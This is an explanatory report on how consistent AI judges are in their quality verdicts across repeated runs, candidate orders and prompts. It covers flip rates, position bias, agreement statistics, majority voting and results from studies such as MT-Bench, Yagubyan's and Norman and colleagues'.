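# Consistency of AI evaluators' quality judgements across sessions and prompts

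## What it means for an AI judge to be consistent

An AI judge is a language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, used to assess the quality of a piece of work. The work may be an answer to a question, an essay, code or a research proposal, and it often comes from another language model. A judge is consistent to the extent that its verdict stays the same when the work has not changed. People use AI judges to avoid reading everything themselves, so a fluke verdict usually goes unnoticed unless somebody tests for it.

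Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give a typical example. A user asked how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life and requested three examples. One model repeated "increasing the money supply" in every item of its list, while the other covered interest rates, inflation and employment, with some explanation of each. The researchers showed both answers to GPT-4 and asked which was better. GPT-4's reply described the first as repetitive and lacking clear examples, and the second as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed".

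In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In pointwise scoring, it gives a single candidate a number or grade. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (100 candidates make 4,950 pairs), while single scores can miss small differences and probably shift more when the judge model changes. Either kind of request may include a rubric, the written criteria that the judge should apply, such as "score factual accuracy from 1 to 5 and ignore style".

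Each judgement also happens inside a session, which is one continuous context. A new session does not include the earlier conversation unless someone supplies it. So a judge that grades fifty essays in one session has its earlier verdicts in its context, unlike one that starts a new session for each essay.

### What people use the verdicts for

AI judges are probably best known for ranking models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a benchmark of 500 hard requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4. Developers also use judges to select high-scoring examples for training data and to supply rewards during training, so that a model learns to produce answers the judge scores highly. *FairJudge* (2026) lists both model evaluation and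 training on preferences as established uses.

Some funders have started to use AI judges on research proposals. At La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, language models score the applications, and two human experts take a quick look at the lowest-scoring ones. The foundation rejects a proposal without full review only if both experts also find it weak, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Human review is a low standard to match, since *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of just 0.2 between reviewers across 4,000 social science proposals. Still, in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) found high variability when they tested model reviewers, though on only six proposals to a British research council. They concluded that the models might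 supplement human review. Variability matters more for an applicant, who gets one verdict on one proposal, than for a leaderboard ranking, where random errors partly cancel across hundreds of verdicts.

The practice became common in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues released with their study of Chatbot Arena. They validated GPT-4 as a judge by comparing its choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people. They also warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy", but agreement with people remained the usual test. In 2024 researchers began to ask whether judges agree with themselves. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, gave a judge each request 100 times, changing only the random seed, the number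 that determines the model's random choices. In a preliminary test, agreement among three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.000 depending on which of the 100 repetitions was used. By 2026 the tests had become much larger. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges.

### What can change between two judgements

An AI judge might give the same essay 7 out of 10 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. One possible cause is random sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but Schroeder and Wood-Doughty argue that this is misleading, because the user sees the same draw repeatedly and learns little about whether it was a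 good one.

The request may have differed too. In a pairwise comparison, the candidates may have appeared in the other order, and many judges show position bias, a systematic preference for the candidate in a particular slot. The wording of the instructions may have changed, and even a slight change can affect the verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that reversing the numbering of a rubric's levels while keeping their definitions changed verdicts by more than the judges' ordinary noise. The earlier context may also have differed, for example if the judge had just read forty weak essays on Tuesday and none on Monday.

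The judge may also be a different model from one session to the next, because companies update the models behind a fixed product name, sometimes without saying so. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks in March and April 2026, and they describe their figures as a snapshot because the models may change.

The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* stresses that the remedy for inconsistency depends on which cause of variation is largest. Statisticians can split the total variation into a component for each cause. A claim that a judge is consistent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of variation, since a judge may give the same answer every time to identical requests and still reverse half its choices when the candidates swap places.

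### Agreeing with itself, following its criteria, being right

A judge is consistent if it agrees with itself. A user may also want to know whether it follows its stated criteria and whether its verdicts track the quality they are supposed to measure, which researchers call validity. Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee having either of the others. Four imaginary judges of grant proposals, each with a rubric that covers only feasibility, illustrate this.

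| Judge | Agrees with itself? | Follows its criteria? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every proposal 7 out of 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Scores feasibility faithfully, when the funder cared about importance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scores the polish of the prose, in a batch where the polished proposals happen to be the feasible ones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scores feasibility, but wavers between 6 and 8 around a correct value of 7 | No | Yes | On average |

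*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) describes something close to the judge that always answers 7. Two small open models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, with the same rubric. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Nine people scored the same answers, and the correlation between the judge's scores and the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. LLaMA-3-8B was also lenient, by 23 points on average. These numbers may not hold for strong judges, because both models are small and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak writer, so there may have been few good answers to tell apart from the bad. But they do show that a judge can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still agree only weakly with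 people. Norman and colleagues found a related pattern in two of the judges they tested, which repeated themselves almost perfectly while heavily favouring one slot.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties of AI judges. Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't affect the relevant quality, such as a change of register. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after a small edit that does affect it. The judges decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, so a quality-changing edit might widen a claim about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators, not models, decided which way each edit should move the verdict. Across seven judges and four domains, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, meaning that the judges missed about two thirds of the quality-changing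 edits.

A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 on invariance (S) and 0 on sensitivity (R), while one that changes its verdict at every edit scores 0 on S and 1 on R. Both judges are useless, yet each would average 0.5, which is why Chen and colleagues refuse to combine S and R into one score. They compared judges at a cut-off where S was at least 0.90, and their R values depend on that choice because a looser cut-off can raise R while lowering S. They also studied only overclaiming, and judges may well detect other changes more readily.

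A judge can also follow its instructions exactly and still produce the wrong result because the instructions are wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents this in a system of several cooperating models. The researchers wanted to count false assertions, but they told the judge to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also flagged models that repeated a teammate's mistake in order to report it. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the original way. A better judge would not have fixed the error, and more data would not have averaged it out, because it fell more heavily on one side of the comparison than on the other. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a way to look for such gaps between a rubric and its purpose. One model writes answers designed to score highly on the rubric, and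 a verifier checks whether those answers violate what the rubric's criterion was meant to capture.

Conversely, an AI judge can give a reasonable score that the criteria do not support. *SAGE* (2026), which concerns grant review, notes that a plausible score may rest on an arithmetic slip or on evidence that belongs to a different criterion. Comparing final scores with experts' scores will not reveal this, so someone has to inspect the reasoning criterion by criterion.

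An AI judge can often be right even when its verdicts vary between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran Qwen 3, an open model, three times on comparisons from MT-Bench. The model gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases, yet it matched human votes 71.9% of the time, more often than the original GPT-4 verdicts did on the same comparisons (67.1%). The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter calls reliability necessary for validity. That must be true at the extreme, since a judge that flips a coin measures nothing, but a judge that is only somewhat inconsistent can still be valid to a degree. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random error but not systematic bias.

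Self-agreement gets so much attention partly because it can be tested without human verdicts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out a procedure that checks a judge's own consistency first and compares the judge with people only if it passes. This order saves the money that would be spent collecting human verdicts for judges that fail the first check. The danger is stopping after that check and never comparing the judge with people.

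### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match. The sets may come from a judge and a person, from two judges, or from one judge on two occasions. The last of these is called the judge's repeat agreement. The weakness of raw agreement is that verdicts can match by chance. Two raters who each approve nearly all items will agree on nearly all of them, even if neither has read them.

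Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random but in the same proportions. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance, and kappa is the fraction of that improvement the raters achieve. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

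A raw agreement of 85% can be respectable or poor, depending on how evenly the verdicts are split. If the judge chooses between two answers and each wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If the judge instead passes or fails pieces of work, and both sets of verdicts contain about 89% passes, chance agreement is 0.89² + 0.11², or roughly 80%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25. Haldar and Hockenmaier give an even more lopsided case, in which one label makes up 95% of the verdicts. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two raters who agree on 90% of items have done slightly worse than chance.

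Zheng and colleagues reported 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people on a favourable measure that left out ties. With two options, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of first-turn votes against a chance level of 33%, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. Norman and colleagues state that 85% agreement on MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of about 0.48 and attribute the whole gap to chance. But with three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap seems to come from ties, because their raw figure excludes the pairs that people called ties and their kappa apparently includes them.

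Kappa compares two sets of verdicts and treats every disagreement alike. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of sets, allows for missing verdicts, and can treat scores of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than scores of 1 and 2. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so its values can be interpreted much like kappa's. Researchers commonly use 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement, and some accept 0.667. For the three runs of Qwen 3 on MT-Bench, alpha was 0.563.

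Consistency in numerical scores can also be measured by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than between repeated scorings of the same item. If the essays in a test are all about equally good, even small differences between scorings will make up most of the variation, and the correlation will be low. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each, and the intraclass correlation was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports 0.977 for Claude Haiku 4.5 over three runs at temperature zero, with 94% of scores identical. Between the two judges in that study, alpha was only 0.627.

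## Asking the same question again

The simplest test of consistency is to send an AI judge the same request many times and count how often its verdict changes.

1. Fix the item, the wording of the prompt, the order of the candidates and the settings, including the temperature. If the provider offers dated versions of the model, choose one and write it down, so that an update halfway through doesn't pass for inconsistency.
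2. Switch off response caching. Some software stores each reply and returns the stored copy when the same request arrives again, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent.
3. Send the request N times, starting a new session each time so that the judge can't see its earlier verdicts.
4. Save the full replies, count the verdicts and work out the repeat flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one.

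For a pairwise comparison with ties, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, writes the flip rate as

FR = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

where n_A, n_B and n_tie count the three verdicts. If fifty calls produce 32 votes for A, 14 for B and 4 ties, the flip rate is 1 − 32/50, or 36%.

Flip rates are easy to misread, partly because they are lower than the chance that two runs disagree. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of f, that chance is 2f(1 − f), so a judge with a flip rate of 20% gives different verdicts in 32% of pairs of runs. The flip rate also depends on the number of repeats, because the most common verdict looks more dominant in a small sample than it really is. A judge that tossed a fair coin would show an average flip rate of 25% with three repeats, 38% with ten and 44% with fifty, so a rate from three runs isn't comparable with a rate from fifty.

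### Why identical requests get different verdicts

Most of the variation comes from random sampling. If a judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, one unusual word early on can change the rest, including the verdict. Norman and colleagues report that judges in earlier studies gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

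Identical requests often produce different replies even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Batching is the main reason a repeated request gets slightly different arithmetic, according to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. People usually attribute the differences to graphics chips, which do many additions in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in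 LLM Inference*, a blog post from an AI company, argues that this explanation is incomplete. Even on a graphics chip, the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

These rounding differences are tiny, and they can change which word the model picks only when two candidates are almost equally likely. Everything the model writes afterwards then builds on that word. In the test reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies. After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can use this fix, but a customer of a commercial provider usually can't.

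Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently GPT-4o mini assigns scores in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. The model scored 200 samples per task ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The scores still varied, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.05 per sample on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages over all the samples were much steadier, with 95% confidence intervals between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. That is precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but neighbours in the benchmark's ranking often differ by no more than the width of these intervals.

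### Fifty verdicts on every pair

Yagubyan's study shows how uneven this variation can be. It uses 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics, with one answer to each task from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged the answers at temperature 1. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, for a total of 8,700 calls.

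The mean flip rate, which is the chance that a verdict differs from the majority, was 13.6% (13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini). Yagubyan describes this as one verdict in seven changing on a re-run, but the chance that two runs disagree is higher. Calculated from the flip rates for individual questions, it is 18% or more for both judges.

Few questions had flip rates near the mean. Each judge's rate was above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions, while the medians were 4% and 6%. In the question-by-question results, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 14. (Yagubyan's summary table has 8 and 10, which seems to be a mistake.) The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question where its most common verdict was a tie. A judge picking at random among the three possible verdicts would have had a rate of about 60%, though Yagubyan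 calls 56% worse than a coin flip.

Both judges had high flip rates on coding questions (39% and 22%) and low ones on knowledge questions. With only two to four questions in each category, this is weak evidence of a pattern, and neither judge's differences between categories were statistically significant. Which questions produced inconsistent verdicts also depended on the judge. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini gave its most common verdict only 27 times out of 50, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times.

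On the 10-point scale, the two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, yet the same judges regularly picked a winner when asked to choose between them. Yagubyan calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap and concludes that a forced choice can turn a negligible difference into a verdict. If so, a leaderboard based on pairwise wins would exaggerate the differences between models.

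The evaluators didn't have to pick a winner, though, because the prompt allowed ties. A tie was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on three questions and GPT-4o-mini's on none. The scores also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little room to express a preference. Even a small gap in scores can be real. Repeated scores of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two averages of fifty has a standard error of about 0.12, and a gap of 0.36 would be three times that. Yagubyan's significance tests could not detect such a gap on a single question, since they pooled all 29 questions and tested whether one model's answers scored higher overall. Perhaps seeing two answers side by side brings out small differences that a 10-point scale hides. No human compared the pairs, so the study can't settle which explanation is right. Single scores are too noisy for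 such fine distinctions. Yagubyan puts the 95% margin of error at 1.2 points either way, so one 8 and one 9 are very weak evidence that two answers differ in quality.

The 13.6% and the other reported flip rates also mix sampling noise with order effects, in unknown proportions. Yagubyan defines consistency with the order of the candidates held fixed, but the experiment shuffled the order from trial to trial. A judge with no randomness that always picks the first answer would have a flip rate of 0 in a fixed order and close to 50% in a shuffled one.

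When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. He attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching, but position bias may explain many of them if the order of the answers was still random. One question had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, as it would if the judge always picked the first answer and the order was random.

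Shuffling the answer order makes another result hard to interpret. Yagubyan reports that the first-presented answer, A, won the majority on 72% of questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. If A means the first slot, a judge that preferred one answer for its content should have split its votes about evenly between A and B, yet GPT-4o-mini chose A all fifty times on ten questions. If A instead means the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, the 72% measures a preference for that model's own answers, which Yagubyan lists as a possible confound.

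Finally, Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality as a stress test. Flip rates should be lower where one answer is clearly better, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for evaluation in general. But it is a reason for caution when comparing models of similar strength, which are often the comparisons people care about.

### Other judges and other tasks

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with the same prompt and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was faithful to its source. In one example, the article describes a white humpback whale off the east coast of Australia, but in the summary the whale is captured off the Western Isles. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was only 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B, even though faithfulness seems easier to judge than overall quality. Running the judges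 up to ten times did not change these values significantly.

On the MT-Bench comparisons, Qwen 3 had an alpha of 0.563, DeepSeek-R1 0.507 and Llama 3.1 0.265. The alpha between different people on the same task was 0.478. Nobody had asked the same person twice, so it's unknown whether people would repeat their own verdicts any better than the models did. Consistency also depended on the criterion. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency but badly for fluency.

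In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) score a company chatbot's answers to users' questions. Each model rated the answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Lau compared the standard deviations, which she reports only in plots. Completeness was the least stable criterion, perhaps because whether anything is missing depends on how much the user wanted to know.

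Lowering the temperature affected the model families very differently. The standard deviation of Gemini's scores dropped to zero or nearly zero, and both GPT models became clearly more consistent. The Claude models barely changed, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0. A team therefore can't assume that temperature 0 will make its judge consistent, and needs to run the repeat test on the model it uses.

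Some of the variation Lau found may not come from changes of judgement. The models sometimes departed from the required format, and the software that extracted the scores then recorded wrong or invalid values. Lau's prompt also told the judge to give 0 on every criterion if the answer amounted to "I don't know". It is unclear whether that rule covers an answer that explains why it can't help, and a judge that applies the rule in some runs but not in others will swing between very low and very high scores. At temperature 1, Gemini's accuracy scores did swing between 0 and 1 on a few questions, though it gave most others 1 every time. Lau doesn't say whether the rule was responsible, but a tester who saved the replies could check.

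By comparison, the two small local judges in Tiwari's study look very steady. They repeated most of their scores exactly, and the average standard deviation was below 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Tiwari's rubric described what each 20-point band meant, which may have helped. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with those of the nine human raters. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, since their scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average.

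Newer models have superseded every judge in these studies. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini predate GPT-5, and the developers of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude have released later generations. Newer judges were generally more consistent in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, so the exact rates reported here are probably out of date. Norman and colleagues measured repeat agreement in judges from 2026, and this report discusses their figures alongside their tests of candidate order.

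### How many votes are enough

The usual remedy is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that this improved agreement with human labels on the summary task. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Taking the majority verdict from three runs raised it from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3.

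They also tried switching off sampling, which gave 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, and concluded that this harms performance. The evidence for that is weak, because the shortfalls against an average single run are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no larger than the normal variation between runs. Switching off sampling does give up the gain from voting, though, because repeated runs then add nothing new to average.

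Some simple probability shows how many votes a judge needs. Suppose that each vote matches the judge's long-run majority with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three matches it if all three votes do or if exactly two do, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A mean flip rate of 13.6% means p = 0.864, so the formula gives 0.645 + 0.305, or about 95%. The same reasoning applies to larger numbers of votes.

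| Chance that one vote matches the majority | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 86.4% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 75% | 84% | 97% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 54% | 56% | 61% |

By this calculation, three votes should have been enough for 95% in Yagubyan's study. He tested this by drawing votes at random from the fifty and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all fifty. Three votes matched only about 90% of the time, and it took 11 to reach 95%.

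The reason is that the average hides a mixture. Take just two questions, one on which the judge is unanimous and another on which each vote matches the majority with probability 0.728. The average is still 0.864. But three votes bring the second question to only 82%, and the first was at 100% already, so the average rises to 91% instead of 95%. Yagubyan's data had many unanimous questions, where extra votes change nothing, and several splits as close as 54 to 46, where extra votes help very slowly. For the 15 questions with average flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (The abstract gives the figure of 15 as if it were for 95%.)

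The target itself is uncertain on the closest questions. If a judge's true split is 54 to 46, a fresh set of fifty votes would favour the other answer about a quarter of the time. It probably makes more sense to record such a pair as a tie than to collect another hundred votes.

Extra votes are most useful on close questions, so Yagubyan suggests screening every comparison with 5 to 10 votes and then collecting 20 to 50 on the ones that look ambiguous. This takes far fewer votes than collecting 50 on every comparison. The screen shouldn't be as short as three votes, because many unstable comparisons would look settled. A judge that splits 60 to 40 gives three identical verdicts 28% of the time and five identical verdicts 9% of the time.

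For numerical scores, the equivalent remedy is to average them. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so Yagubyan's margin of 1.2 points for a single score would fall to 0.4 for the average of nine scores.

### When the majority is wrong

These percentages describe how well voting recovers the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Voting tends to remove the judge's less frequent verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. If each vote is correct with probability 0.40, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time.

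*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how common confident errors can be. It tests models on answering questions rather than judging quality, so the correct answers are known. In the study, 53 people on a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. One question set was GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate.

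These weren't pure repeat tests. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that the participants wrote their own prompts, so the runs on one question used different prompts, and that nobody logged the model versions. Ding repeated part of the experiment with one prompt and a dated version of each model, taking 20 answers to each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1's average agreement with itself was again 0.89, and its majority answer was right 48% of the time. The 48% doesn't carry over to AI judges, because judging two essays is a different task from answering a science question. But the mechanism plausibly does, because adding more votes doesn't correct a misconception that affects every run.

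Repeating the question also doesn't remove a judge's unusual standard. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 judge whether answers were faithful to a source text. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score on 90% of the samples. Even when an answer matched the reference exactly, GPT-4o mini marked it down unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, whereas Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Across their metrics, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of GPT-4o mini. More runs would have measured GPT-4o mini's strictness more precisely, but wouldn't have shown whether the benchmark should be that strict.

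## Changing the order and the form of comparison

Repeating an identical request can't reveal position bias, because the answers stay in the same order every time. An AI judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every repeat, but reverses its verdict on every pair when the answers are swapped.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge compares each pair twice, once with A first and once with B first. The order flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred candidate changes. P(first wins) is the share of all verdicts that favour the candidate shown first, and position bias is the distance of that share from 0.5. Each candidate is shown first once, so a judge that ignores position picks the first one exactly half the time, however unequal the candidates are.

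Leave ties aside for a moment, and suppose the judge picks the first slot in both orders on a share a of the pairs, and the second slot in both orders on a share b. On every other pair it picks the same candidate twice, which means the first slot once and the second slot once. Then

order flip rate = a + b

position bias = |a − b| / 2

A judge that always picks the first slot has a flip rate of 100% and a position bias of 0.5, the highest possible value. A judge that picks the first slot in both orders on half the pairs, and the second slot in both orders on the other half, also flips on every pair, but its bias is 0 because the two tendencies cancel. So a judge can have a low position bias even when order changes its verdicts. A low flip rate doesn't show good judgement either, since a judge that always picks the longer answer never flips.

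Some flips are noise. A judge that picks at random will flip on half the pairs, even though the order has no effect on its choices. To interpret a flip rate, a tester therefore needs to know how often two runs in the same order disagree.

### Twenty-one judges in both orders

Norman and colleagues report both figures for 17 of their 21 judges. The models came from nine providers, ran at temperature 0 and received the same pairwise prompt. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human verdicts. JudgeBench supplied 350 items in mathematics, coding, writing and analysis, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a good and a bad answer. On MT-Bench and JudgeBench, the 17 judges evaluated each pair in both orders and repeated the evaluation three to five times with caching off.

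The researchers measured repeat agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is not a percentage. Across 16 judges, alpha averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench (the full table of 17 judges gives 0.944 and 0.913). The mean order flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. Individual judges differed a lot, as this selection shows.

| Judge | Repeat agreement, MT-Bench | Order flips, MT-Bench | Order flips, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
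|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.083 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.038 |

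Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat agreement of all the judges and also the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox and also found it in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Alpha puts an upper limit on how many of these flips could be noise. With three possible verdicts, the chance disagreement that alpha corrects for can't exceed two thirds, so two runs of Qwen 3 8B in the same order disagreed on at most 0.008 × 2/3 of the pairs, or about 0.5%. Nearly all of its 18.9% flip rate must therefore come from the order. The limit is 7.5% for Minimax M2.7, which had a flip rate of 18.1%, and 2.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a flip rate of only 3.8%. Most of Opus's flips may therefore be ordinary noise.

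Minimax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen 3 8B but had a position bias of only 0.020, presumably because it favoured the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Norman and colleagues recommend checking that position bias is below 0.10 whenever repeat agreement exceeds 0.95, but this check can miss frequent flips. GPT-4o-mini passes it on MT-Bench, yet reversed its choice on 38% of JudgeBench pairs. The check should also include the flip rate.

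By the formula above, position bias can't exceed half the order flip rate, but the reported bias does for nine of the 17 judges. Qwen 3 8B has a flip rate of 18.9%, so its bias should be at most 0.095, about half the reported value. Ties may explain the discrepancy. If a tie counts as the first slot not winning, a judge that favours neither slot but calls 20% of pairs ties would have P(first wins) = 0.4 and an apparent bias of 0.1. Norman and colleagues don't say how they treated ties here, so the flip rates are probably more reliable evidence.

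Flip rates were at least 1.5 times as high on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench for ten of the 17 judges in the table (the paper's text says seven of 16). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower flip rates on JudgeBench. They also agreed best with JudgeBench's labels, with kappas of 0.875 and 0.841, compared with 0.283 for Llama 3.3 70B. A plausible explanation is that judges rely on position when they can't tell which answer is correct.

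The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so small differences move a judge several places. Norman and colleagues also looked for a preference for longer answers and found almost none, with correlations between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for every judge.

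These results all come from one prompt template, English text and a single five-week period. The researchers also switched off or restricted reasoning in seven models that normally reason before they answer. They had predicted that three of these would have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.094. They conclude that a thinking architecture doesn't reliably reduce position bias, but the evidence for this is weak because the models' reasoning was suppressed during the test.

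### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human verdict 84.8% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.489, a gap of about 36 percentage points. The other judges had gaps of between 34 and 41 points. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but that explains only about 8 of the 36 points, because 84.8% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.77. At that level of chance, a kappa of 0.489 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 66%, so the two figures can't come from the same set of comparisons.

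The difference almost certainly comes from the human ties, which the raw figure excludes. Norman and colleagues don't state that kappa includes them, but a chance level of one third only makes sense if it does. The size of the drop also fits, since ties on 22% of the pairs would lower agreement from 84.8% to 66% if a judge never matched a human tie. GPT-4's agreement fell just as far when Zheng and colleagues counted ties.

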